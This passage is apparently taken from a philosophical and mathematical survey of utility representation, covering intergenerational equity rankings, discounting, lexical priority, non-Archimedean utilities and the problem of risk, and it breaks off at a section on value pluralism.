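Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function represents a ranking that meets both conditions. Their proof pairs every fraction between 0 and 1 with a different generation, leaving no generation out. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the sequence in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(r) be the same sequence with its first 0 changed to a 1.

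| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | ... |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| x⁺(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |

By Pareto, x⁺(r) is better than x(r), so a utility function would give x⁺(r) a higher value, with an interval between the two values. If s is any number larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, and the generations paired with those fractions have a 1 in x(s) but a 0 in x(r).

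Pareto may not tell us directly how x(s) compares with x⁺(r), because the extra 1 may belong to a generation that has a 0 in x(s). In the table, generation 1 is better off in x⁺(0.3) than in x(0.45). But finite anonymity lets us swap generation 1 with generation 2, whose fraction lies between 0.3 and 0.45. The result is exactly as good as x⁺(0.3), and x(0.45) is better than it for generation 7 and infinitely many others, and worse for nobody. The same swap works for any r and s, so:

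u(x(r)) < u(x⁺(r)) < u(x(s)) < u(x⁺(s))

Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore needs its own interval, and no two of these intervals overlap. As with the lexical plane, there are uncountably many intervals, but only countably many can fit on the real line without overlapping.

Discontinuity is not the cause. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking meets both conditions when welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. But when welfare can only be 0 or 1, every ranking is continuous if we measure the distance between two sequences by their largest difference in any generation, because any two different sequences are then at distance 1.

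### A complete ranking that meets both conditions

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete ranking meets both conditions. He used a form of a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, according to which every incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its strict comparisons and ties.

To see why, suppose A and B are incomparable. We can put A above B. Transitivity then requires us to put everything at least as good as A above everything that B is at least as good as. This never reverses an existing comparison. If x is at least as good as A, and B is at least as good as y, then y cannot already be at least as good as x, because that would make B at least as good as A, and the two would be comparable. With finitely many options, we can repeat this step until every pair is ranked. For uncountable sets, the proof uses the axiom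 of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices without a rule for making them.

Svensson started with an incomplete ranking in which one sequence is at least as good as another if, after we rearrange finitely many of its generations, it is at least as good for every generation. This ranking meets both conditions, and so does every complete ranking that extends it.

The initial ranking leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) incomparable, because a finite rearrangement cannot change the pattern of distant generations. Some complete extensions rank the first sequence higher and others rank the second higher. Szpilrajn's theorem gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

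### Why nobody can describe such a ranking

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this arbitrariness is unavoidable. Suppose we generate two sequences, X and Y, by tossing a fair coin for every generation. If a complete ranking meets both conditions, the event that X is at least as good as Y has no well-defined probability; that is, the ranking is not measurable.

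Suppose the event "X is better than Y" were measurable. By finite anonymity, rearranging finitely many tosses in either sequence doesn't affect whether X is better than Y. A standard theorem in probability then implies that this event has probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, "Y is better than X" has the same probability. The two events can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and X and Y are equally good with probability 1.

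There must then be some fixed sequence z that is exactly as good as almost every random sequence. If we reverse the first toss of a random sequence, the new sequence is just as random, so almost certainly both are exactly as good as z and therefore equally good. But they differ in one generation's welfare, so by Pareto one is better than the other, which is a contradiction.

Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the usual axioms of set theory, with the axiom of choice replaced by a weaker axiom called dependent choice, are not enough to prove that non-measurable sets exist. His proof relies on an extra assumption about very large infinite sets. Zame remarks that dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics, but it is not enough for Svensson's result. Some formula may define a ranking that meets both conditions, but no one can prove that it does from the standard axioms, even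 with the full axiom of choice.

Lauwers (2010) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. Lauwers uses an infinite set of dates to divide the generations into blocks, then compares the sequence in which the odd-numbered blocks have good lives with the one in which the even-numbered blocks do. Removing the earliest date renumbers the blocks, so odd becomes even. Lauwers shows that we can always remove dates in a way that changes whether the ranking puts the even-numbered sequence higher. Every infinite set of dates therefore has an infinite subset for which the ranking puts that sequence higher and another for which it does not. Set theorists call such a collection of sets non-Ramsey, and in 1977 Adrian Mathias showed that dependent choice is not enough to prove that one exists. Lauwers's proof needs only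 a weaker form of Pareto, which applies when infinitely many generations gain.

Zame also claimed that any ranking that meets finite anonymity fails to rank almost all pairs strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* shows that this is false. They modify Svensson's construction so that two sequences tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Two random sequences then almost certainly have a strict ranking. Zame's other theorems are correct, because his mistake concerned non-measurable sets and their proofs apply the faulty step only to sets assumed to be measurable. A complete ranking can therefore rank almost all pairs strictly even though nobody can find out which sequences it ranks higher.

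No ranking that someone can describe satisfies completeness, finite anonymity and Pareto together. Lauwers (2014) argues in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that a ranking with all three properties is useless for deciding what we owe to later generations.

### Discounting

Discounting gives up finite anonymity. It multiplies each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate, for some α between 0 and 1:

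u(x) = x₁ + αx₂ + α²x₃ + ...

The sum is always finite, and any gain to any generation increases it, so Pareto holds. Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few conditions on rankings of consumption over time imply a similar formula, which uses the utility of each generation's consumption instead of its welfare. The most distinctive condition is stationarity. If the first generation has the same consumption in two sequences, removing that generation from both does not change how they compare.

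Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. At 1.4% a year, investing a dollar today is better than spending it only if it returns more than about $16 in 200 years. At 2.7%, it must return more than about $206.

A low discount rate does not always protect distant generations either. Lauwers imagines a forest that can support every generation at a welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can live at 0.1 while the forest grows, and the next n can live at 1 and use it up, leaving 0 for everyone afterwards. With a discount factor of α = 0.99, the best n is 79, and discounting ranks this plan above the sustainable one. Moving α closer to 1 increases the best n and so delays the loss of the forest, but the plan that destroys it still ranks higher.

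Kenneth Arrow defended discounting on the grounds that, if an investment benefits every later generation forever, treating generations equally seems to require the first to sacrifice almost everything for it. Koopmans thought it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption to avoid such a sacrifice. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes welfare will not fall over time. It is much less persuasive in the forest case, where the later generations would have nothing.

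### Weaker Pareto conditions

We can instead keep finite anonymity and say that a sequence must rank higher only when enough generations gain. The weakest version, weak Pareto, applies only when every generation gains. If each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1, weak Pareto requires only that the sequence of all ones rank above the sequence of all zeros. The minimum welfare in a sequence is then a suitable utility function, although it is 0 for every sequence that contains even one 0.

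Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study a stronger condition, which applies when all but finitely many generations gain and none loses. For sequences of zeros and ones, their construction amounts to counting the bad lives. A sequence with k zeros can have utility 1/(1 + k), and one with infinitely many zeros can have utility 0. This function distinguishes one bad life from two, but it gives (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) the same utility as a bad life for everyone.

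A utility function can reflect more gains than this, but Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) proved in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that it cannot reflect every gain to infinitely many generations. Dubey and Laguzzi survey the conditions in between. Some depend on the share of the first n generations that gain, and on how that share changes as n increases.

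| Who must gain, if nobody loses, for the sequence to rank higher | Does a utility function exist for zeros and ones? |
|---|---|
| At least one generation | No |
| Infinitely many generations | No |
| A share that keeps returning above some fixed positive level | No |
| A share that eventually stays above some fixed positive level | Yes |
| All but finitely many generations | Yes |
| Every generation | Yes |

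The positive results also depend on which welfare levels are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a utility function satisfying finite anonymity and their condition exists exactly when the possible levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, which have no first or last member. If welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, the levels include ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., which are ordered this way, so no suitable utility function exists, even under weak Pareto. A complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and Dubey and Laguzzi's condition still exists, but again nobody can construct one explicitly.

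### Overtaking and other incomplete rules

We can also keep both conditions and give up completeness. The best-known rule of this kind is *overtaking*, which economists developed in the 1960s. One sequence is better than another if its running total of welfare stays higher from some generation onwards, and the two are equally good if their running totals stay equal from some generation onwards.

Overtaking meets both conditions. A gain to one generation raises every later total, and swapping two generations has no effect on the totals once both have passed. But some pairs remain incomparable. For example:

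A = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...)

B = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...)

A's running total minus B's repeats the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0 forever, so neither sequence stays ahead and the totals do not stay equal.

We could fill this gap by declaring certain sets of dates decisive. Lauwers describes doing this with an *ultrafilter*, a consistent selection of sets of whole numbers that includes either each set or its complement, but never both. The dates at which A is ahead, those at which B is ahead and those at which they are level divide the whole numbers into three sets, and an ultrafilter contains exactly one of them. That set determines whether A is better, B is better or they are equally good. This makes overtaking complete, but the ultrafilter must contain no finite set, and nobody can construct such an ultrafilter explicitly.

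Leaving gaps in the ranking does not make suitable numbers possible either. Crespo and colleagues, in a 2007 working paper with the same title as their later article, showed that no real-valued function always gives a higher number to a sequence that overtakes another. The Basu–Mitra proof applies here because x(s) has infinitely many more good lives than x(r), so it overtakes x⁺(r) wherever the extra 1 is.

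Another objection to overtaking is that it depends on the order in which we add up the generations. Let C be (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) and D be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...). C overtakes D, but applying the same infinite rearrangement to both turns C into D and D into C. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, consider this unacceptable if the order is irrelevant. They also point out that infinitely many people within one generation have no natural order in which to add up their welfare. They therefore require *permutation invariance*, which means that rearranging the people in the same way in both options never changes how the options compare.

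Pareto and permutation invariance together rule out completeness, a result that Goodman and Lederman credit to Amanda Askell (2018). Neither C nor D can be better than the other, because exchanging them would reverse the ranking. If they were equally good, removing one of C's good lives would give a sequence, C⁻, that is worse than C by Pareto and therefore worse than D. But C⁻ and D still have infinitely many good lives each and none in common, so some rearrangement exchanges them too, and C⁻ would also have to be better than D, which is a contradiction. C and D are therefore incomparable. Unlike the results of Zame and Lauwers, this rules out even a complete ranking that nobody could describe.

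Goodman and Lederman also determine how much incompleteness is necessary when welfare is 0 or 1. A ranking that meets both conditions can count one option as at least as good as another only if finitely many people are worse off in it and at least as many are better off. It can make all of these comparisons, but no others. It therefore cannot rank C against D, even though two people in every three have good lives in C and only one in three does in D. Anyone who thinks C is better must give up permutation invariance, for example by allowing the order of the generations to matter. Giving up Pareto would not help, because permutation invariance alone prevents C from being better than D.

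## Values that outrank any amount of another value

Some philosophers have held that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. W. D. Ross thought no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, and Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Such views resemble the lexical ordering of the plane, which no utility function can represent. Whether a utility function can represent these views depends on how one good outranks the other and on how the view applies to risky choices.

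### Trumping, discontinuity and lexical priority

Enough of one good usually makes up for the loss of another. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. Adding enough days in Copenhagen will probably reverse her preference. They call this the Archimedean property, after the property of real numbers that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any given number.

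James Griffin described two ways in which one value can outrank any amount of another. A *trumps* B if any amount of A, however small, outranks any amount of B. There is a *discontinuity* if "enough of A outranks any amount of B", even if a small amount of A does not. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call these relations strong and weak superiority.

Griffin found it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years that are barely worth living. Derek Parfit preferred a "Century of Ecstasy" to a "Drab Eternity" whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. The same idea could block what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, larger population in which every life is barely worth living. This conclusion follows if we rank populations by total welfare, but not if enough very happy lives outrank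 any number of lives barely worth living.

Lexical priority is stronger than trumping, because it requires any advantage in A, however small, to outweigh any advantage in B, even when the options contain both goods. Suppose that zero, one and two units of A are worth 0, 1 and 1.5, and that b units of B add b/(1 + b), which is always less than 1. One unit of A is better than any amount of B alone, so A trumps B. But A does not have lexical priority over B, because one unit of A with nine of B is worth 1.9, while two units of A with no B are worth only 1.5.

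Discontinuity is also possible without trumping. If each unit of A is worth 1 and b units of B are worth 3b/(1 + b), one unit of B is worth 1.5, so it is better than one unit of A. But three units of A are better than any amount of B.

Here B becomes less valuable as it accumulates, but Griffin denied that his view depended on this. Suppose that replacing part of an option with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. If k units of B are at least as good as one unit of A, we can replace units of A one at a time, so 2k units of B are at least as good as two units of A, 3k are at least as good as three, and so on. No number of units of A then outranks every amount of B. Given this replacement condition and a complete ranking, a discontinuity is possible only if A trumps B. Karsten Klint Jensen proved this in 2008 from a slightly stronger condition, and Cato (2026) showed in *Weak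 Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that the replacement condition is enough. Griffin therefore cannot hold both that B keeps its full value however much of it there is and that enough of A, but not a little, outranks any amount of B.

Both numerical examples use ordinary real numbers, so one good can outrank any amount of another without being infinitely better. *On Millian Discontinuities* makes this point against Jesper Ryberg, who had assumed that superiority requires an infinite difference in value.

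### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Even when a utility function ranks certain outcomes correctly, it may rank lotteries wrongly. The standard theory of utility for lotteries is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has four axioms. The ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and it must also satisfy:

- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery with some positive chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one with the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
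- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking of lotteries meets all four axioms exactly when each outcome has a real-valued utility such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. These utilities are cardinal, and a lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

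The proof extends the method that gave the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Let X be the best outcome and Z the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between X and Z, and we take the chance of X in that lottery as the outcome's utility. Independence implies that a higher chance of X is always better, so this chance is unique. Independence also lets us replace each prize in any lottery with its equivalent lottery between X and Z. For example, an even chance of prizes with utilities 0.8 and 0.2 becomes a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of Z. Every lottery therefore reduces to one between X and Z, in which the chance of X equals the original lottery's expected utility.

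Lexical priority violates the continuity axiom. Let (a, b) be an outcome with amount a of a higher value and amount b of a lower one. A natural way to rank lotteries lexically is to average each amount separately and compare the averages lexically. This ranking satisfies the other three axioms. It orders the outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) from best to worst. A lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise has averages (p, 0). It is better than (0, 1) whenever p is above zero and worse when p is zero, so no lottery between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one.

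The earlier formula a + b/(1 + b) puts outcomes that are certain in lexical order when a is a whole number, but it fails under risk. The outcome (0, 9) scores 0.9, while an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0) has an expected score of 0.5. Lexical expected value ranks the lottery higher because its average a is 0.5, compared with 0 for the certain outcome.

No other real-valued score avoids this problem. Suppose that (1, 0) scores D more than (0, 0), and (0, 1) scores d more than (0, 0). Any chance of (1, 0) smaller than d/D, with (0, 0) otherwise, then has a lower expected score than (0, 1) for certain. A weighted sum does give the right order if probabilities come in fixed steps. For example, if every probability is a multiple of one in a million and b never exceeds 100, a weight of more than 100 million on a is enough. But as the steps get smaller, the weight has to grow without limit, just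 as it does when measurements of a become finer.

### Vectors compared lexically

In the 1950s Melvin Hausner showed that a version of the theorem still holds without continuity if vectors replace single utilities. We average each coordinate separately and compare the averages lexically. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, applies this to the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. A death gets (−1, 0), and n headaches get (0, −n).

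The vectors have an advantage over giving death an infinite disutility. Suppose a doctor can choose among three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease but have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If death had infinite disutility, any positive chance of it would be an infinite expected loss, so all three medicines would have the same expected utility. With vectors, their values are (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best.

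We can add any multiple of the first coordinate of these vectors to the second without changing the ranking, because the second matters only when the first coordinates are equal. If we add 1,000 times the first to the second, a death becomes (−1, −1,000) and a headache remains (0, −1), but the −1,000 does not mean that a death is as bad as 1,000 headaches.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends Hausner's theorem to lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. He strengthens independence as follows. Suppose two lotteries depend on the answer to the same question, which may have infinitely many possible answers. If the first lottery is at least as good as the second given every answer, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given some answer with positive probability, it is strictly better overall.

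Russell proves that a complete ranking of lotteries satisfies this principle exactly when it can be represented by lexically ordered sequences of real numbers between −1 and 1. The sequences can be infinitely long and, like the ordinals, can even continue past every whole-numbered position. But they always have a first coordinate, so there can be no endless series of lotteries each infinitely better than the one before.

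The limits of −1 and 1 also rule out the St Petersburg lottery, which has a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on. This lottery would be better than each of its prizes, so whichever prize it yielded, the person would rather have a fresh ticket. By Russell's principle, the lottery would then be better than itself. Giving up continuity therefore does not solve the St Petersburg puzzle, although some philosophers had suggested it might.

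These limits apply to every coordinate, including the less important ones. If n headaches always get (0, −n), we can build a St Petersburg lottery out of headaches. Anyone who accepts Russell's principle must therefore accept that the total badness of headaches has a limit. But with such a limit, we can already rank a death as worse than any number of headaches using a single real-valued utility function. In Smith's example, one headache gets −1, two get −1.5, three get −1.75 and so on, and a death gets −2. Smith objects that each further person's headache then counts for less than the one before. This function also differs from lexical priority in how it ranks risky options. A 60% chance of a death has an expected utility of −1.2, so it is less bad than two headaches for certain.

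### Lists of yes-or-no questions

Chipman's theorem covers any complete ranking, however many levels it has. For each option z, we can ask of every option whether it is at least as good as z. The axiom of choice lets us put these questions in an order in which every group of them has a first member. To compare two options, we find the first question on which their answers differ and rank the one with the "yes" higher. This always gives the right result because, if x is better than y, every question with the answer "yes" for y also has the answer "yes" for x, and the question about x has the answer "yes" for x and "no" for y.

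The economist Michael Mandler measures how complicated a ranking is by the length of the shortest such list. The questions can be much more efficient than Chipman's. Ten are enough to distinguish 1,024 levels, because each can halve the remaining range.

If a ranking has a utility function, one endless list of yes-or-no questions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is enough to rank the options. For each fraction r, we ask whether an option's utility is at least r. Conversely, if one such list is enough, there is a utility function. An option's utility is the decimal we get by writing 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no", so the answers "yes", "no", "yes" and so on give 0.101.... The lexical plane needs two endless lists. The first is about the first coordinate, and if two options get the same answers to all of it, we use the second list, which is about the second coordinate. By this measure, the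 lexical plane is only slightly more complicated than a ranking with a utility function.

Chipman's and Mandler's methods apply to rankings that no list of two or three numbers could represent. But the answers only put the options in order, so we cannot rank lotteries by averaging the answers.

### Hyperreal and surreal utilities

Another approach keeps a single number for each option but uses a larger number system. The *hyperreal* numbers include the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than every real number, and infinitesimals closer to zero than any nonzero real number. The usual rules of arithmetic still apply. If H is a positive infinite hyperreal, giving each option (a, b) the utility Ha + b represents lexical expected value. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0) has an expected utility of H/2, which is larger than 9, the utility of (0, 9).

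In *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, Hammond (1997) explains how to construct these numbers from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... gives an infinite number, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... gives an infinitesimal. An ultrafilter, the device that can make overtaking complete, selects certain sets of positions as decisive, and one sequence counts as larger than another if it is larger at every position in a decisive set. Hammond finds the result hard to interpret, partly because the decisive sets can be very sparse. If we divide the positions into a million groups, each containing every millionth position, one of those groups must be decisive. He prefers a much smaller system, built from the real numbers and one infinitesimal. He uses it for probabilities in game theory, where players need to consider moves that should never happen. The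 resulting ranking is again lexical.

Hyperreal utilities can represent every lexical ranking. They can also represent some other rankings that violate continuity, and *When No Price Is Right*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, cites examples from Joseph Halpern. Another example is an endless series of outcomes worth 1, H, H², H³ and so on, where H is infinite. Each outcome is infinitely better than the one before, so no value is important enough to be the first coordinate of a vector. Russell's principle rules out such a series, so anyone who accepts the principle has less reason to want the extra numbers that the hyperreals provide.

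The *surreal* numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced, contain all the real numbers and all the ordinals, together with numbers such as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use them to compare gambles with infinitely good outcomes. An even chance of an infinitely good outcome or nothing should be worse than an even chance of the same outcome or 10,000 units of utility. Both gambles have infinite expected utility if the infinitely good outcome has utility ∞, but if it has utility ω, their expected utilities are ω/2 and ω/2 + 5,000.

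Chen and Rubio also prove a surreal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which keeps the continuity axiom but allows surreal probabilities. The axiom requires some lottery between the best and worst of three outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. With the utility ωa + b, for example, a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability 9/ω and (0, 0) otherwise is exactly as good as (0, 9). These preferences satisfy continuity only if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

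| Option | Expected value of a + b/(1 + b) | Vector of averages | Expected value of ωa + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 9) for certain | 0.9 | (0, 9) | 9 |
| A 1/2 chance of (1, 0), otherwise (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | ω/2 |
| A 1/ω chance of (1, 0), otherwise (0, 0) | 1/ω | (1/ω, 0) | 1 |

Vectors and surreal utilities treat the first two options alike but differ on the third. If a person prefers even an infinitesimal chance of the higher value to any amount of the lower one, vectors can represent her ranking but surreal utility cannot. Chen and Rubio concede this, and describe a woman who thinks Odin more likely to exist than Ra, expects an infinitely good afterlife from worshipping whichever god is real, and would not worship Ra instead for any amount of money. Surreal utility can represent her preference if the difference between the two probabilities is a real number. If the difference is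 a small enough infinitesimal, surreal utility implies that some sum of money would change her mind.

Schervish and colleagues make the related point that the hyperreals violate the Archimedean property when copies are counted with ordinary whole numbers, but satisfy it when they are counted with hyperreal "whole numbers". If H is an infinite hyperreal, no ordinary whole number of copies of 1 adds up to more than H, but an infinite hyperreal "whole number" of copies does.

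Chen and Rubio's theorem applies only when there are finitely many possible states of the world, so it does not settle how to treat St Petersburg lotteries, which Russell's theorem excludes.

### The objection from risk

Under lexical expected value, the lower value matters only when two options have exactly the same expected amount of the higher one, which almost never happens. Suppose someone could take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, with a one in ten million chance of causing a fatal accident. If lives have lexical priority over headaches, she should not drive, however many headaches the painkillers would relieve.

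Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for theories that prohibit some acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier endangers several people. We can save them only by killing him, and we do not know whether he is acting intentionally. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the objection to every theory with lexical priority, including Parfit's suggestion that any loss of the best things in life outweighs any gain in lesser goods. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing an artistic masterpiece if we pay for enough training. If even a tiny chance of a masterpiece has lexical priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. If the priority applies only when a masterpiece is certain, it never applies, because we can never be certain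 of one.

A possible compromise is to give the higher value priority only when its probability exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and two artists each need $10,000 for an independent 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. A donor considering either artist alone should give the money to the poor instead. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so she should support both. Making both gifts is then right, even though each gift considered separately is wrong whether or not she makes the other.

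We could avoid this by applying the threshold to a person's whole course of action. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose a society may not take more than a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and it convicts only defendants whose chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. After a million convictions at close to that risk, it has almost certainly punished someone innocent, so even this cautious system would be prohibited. If each juror counts only the risks she has helped to create, the standard of proof depends on how many juries she has served on.

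The threshold could also apply to the risk that each individual faces, but this leads to worse results. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each. With a threshold of 10%, he may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each civilian's risk is exactly 10%.

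Another reply is to restrict lexical priority to things people can know for certain, such as their own intentions. A rule against intentionally harming innocent people would then permit acts with a small risk of accidental harm. But people can be unsure whether the person they intend to harm is innocent, so the same question about probabilities arises again.

Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance about risk. He proposes that we ignore very improbable outcomes, an idea Martin Smith develops. If we ignore chances below one in five million, we can disregard the fatal accident, and the person may drive to the pharmacy. We would still have to accept any number of headaches to prevent a certain death.

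Smith shows that whether a chance is small enough to ignore depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we may ignore a chance of one in ten million, but not one in a million. Someone picks a pill at random for a friend with a headache from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, so we can't ignore it. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a one in ten million chance, and we may ignore all ten. If we count every pill in the pile as a separate outcome, we ignore all ten million possibilities and have nothing left to evaluate.

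Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is very improbable compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. This always leaves at least one outcome, but the result still depends on how finely we divide the others. Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive would need one, such as brake failure, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, however finely we divide the outcomes.

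The solution has odd consequences. If only one of the ten million pills is poisoned, we still may not ignore the possibility of picking it, because picking it would need no special explanation. Yet we may ignore the fatal crash, which is exactly as probable. Smith also treats "A or B happens" as only as abnormal as the less abnormal of A and B. A fatal crash on at least one of 100 million short drives then counts as just as abnormal as a fatal crash on one particular drive, although it is almost certain. Ignoring abnormal outcomes may suit one person deciding about one drive, but it would be a poor rule for setting road safety policy.

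Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority, assign every reason a finite weight, and multiply that weight by the probability that the reason applies. Suppose a drive to relieve one headache carries a one in ten million chance of a death. If the drive is worth taking, that chance of a death is no worse than the headache, so a death is no worse than ten million headaches. Someone who would take the drive but rejects that conclusion has to reject this way of combining probability and value.

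### The objection from small steps

Lexical priority seems most plausible between very different things, such as ecstasy and mild contentment, but a long series of small steps may connect them. Quality of life might be divided into a hundred levels, from 100 at the top to 1 at the bottom, with only a slight difference between neighbouring levels. If enough years at level 100 are better than any number at level 1, then enough years at some level must be better than any number at the level just below it.

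Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's result follows from completeness and transitivity. The assumption is that some number of years at level 100 is better than any number at level 1. Suppose that no two neighbouring levels are related in this way. Then, by completeness, for any number of years at level 100, some number at level 99 is at least as good. For that number of years at level 99, some number at level 98 is at least as good, and so on down to level 1. By transitivity, some number of years at level 1 is at least as good as the original years at level 100, which contradicts the assumption.

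It seems hard to believe that a slight drop in quality could matter so much, but one reply accepts the jump and denies that it is radical. Suppose that n years at level q are worth qn/(n + 1), and consider only levels 100 to 10. One year at level 100 is worth 50, more than any number of years at level 10. Fifty-seven years at level 57 are worth slightly more than 56, and so more than any number of years at level 56. But two years at level 56 are better than one at level 57. The same pattern holds for every pair of adjacent levels, so each level has a discontinuity with the one below but does not trump it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz likewise conclude in *Millian Superiorities* that some breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than other philosophers had suggested.

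This reply works only if additional years become less valuable. Under the replacement condition in Jensen's and Cato's results, there must be some level at which a single year is better than any number of years at a slightly worse level. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* suggests a reason to reject that condition for pain. Enough mild pain might be worse than any one component of intense suffering, such as despair. But several such components at once might make suffering unbearable, and so worse than any amount of mild pain. On this view, how bad a component is depends on what accompanies it.

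Denying completeness avoids the jump even if the replacement condition holds. Suppose 99 reasonable views each place a single break between a different pair of neighbouring levels. On each view, any time above the break outranks any amount of time below it, and time on the same side of the break is ranked by level multiplied by years. One option counts as better than another only if all 99 views agree. One year at level 100 is then better than any number of years at level 1, but no level outranks the one just below it in this way, because only one view puts a break between them.

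The drawback is that some comparisons that seem easy no longer have an answer. Ten years at level 57 and a thousand years at level 56 are incomparable, because the thousand years are better on 98 views and the ten years are better on one. Someone might instead weight the views by plausibility, but if a majority favoured each step down, enough years at level 1 would again be better than a year at level 100.

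A similar series of steps is a problem for any view on which continuity fails only for extreme differences. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) discusses Larry Temkin's version of the problem. Temkin finds it intuitive that a chance of a small gain can compensate for a risk of a small loss, but that no chance of a small gain can compensate for even a tiny risk of a huge loss. Let W, X, Y and Z be outcomes in order from best to worst. Suppose X is as good as an even chance of W or Y, and Y is as good as an even chance of X or Z. Substituting the second lottery for Y in the first shows that X is as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of W, a 1/4 chance of X and a 1/4 chance of Z. By independence, we can remove the 1/4 chance of X from both sides, so X is as good as a 2/3 chance of W and a 1/3 chance of Z.

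Repeating this process extends the series to outcomes as bad as we like. The risk of the worst outcome shrinks but never reaches zero, so a chance of moving from X to W always compensates for some risk of disaster. Temkin's discussion suggests that we should give up transitivity. Someone who keeps transitivity and independence, and still believes that no small gain is worth any risk of disaster, must hold that continuity already fails at one of the small steps.

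## Arguments that some options cannot be ranked

Denying completeness was one way to avoid an abrupt break between neighbouring levels of quality. But most philosophers who deny it do so because they think the options in some ordinary choices, such as Raz's choice between law and music, cannot be ranked.

### Several values, one ranking

Isaiah Berlin held that there are many ultimate values, that they often conflict, and that choosing between them can mean a loss that nothing makes up for. This view is called value pluralism, and some writers infer from it that no utility function can represent value. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper about giving AI systems human values, argues that a utility function would rank every state of the world, and that if pluralism is true, no such ranking exists. On this view, any weights used to add up several values are arbitrary, because there are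 no right weights to discover.

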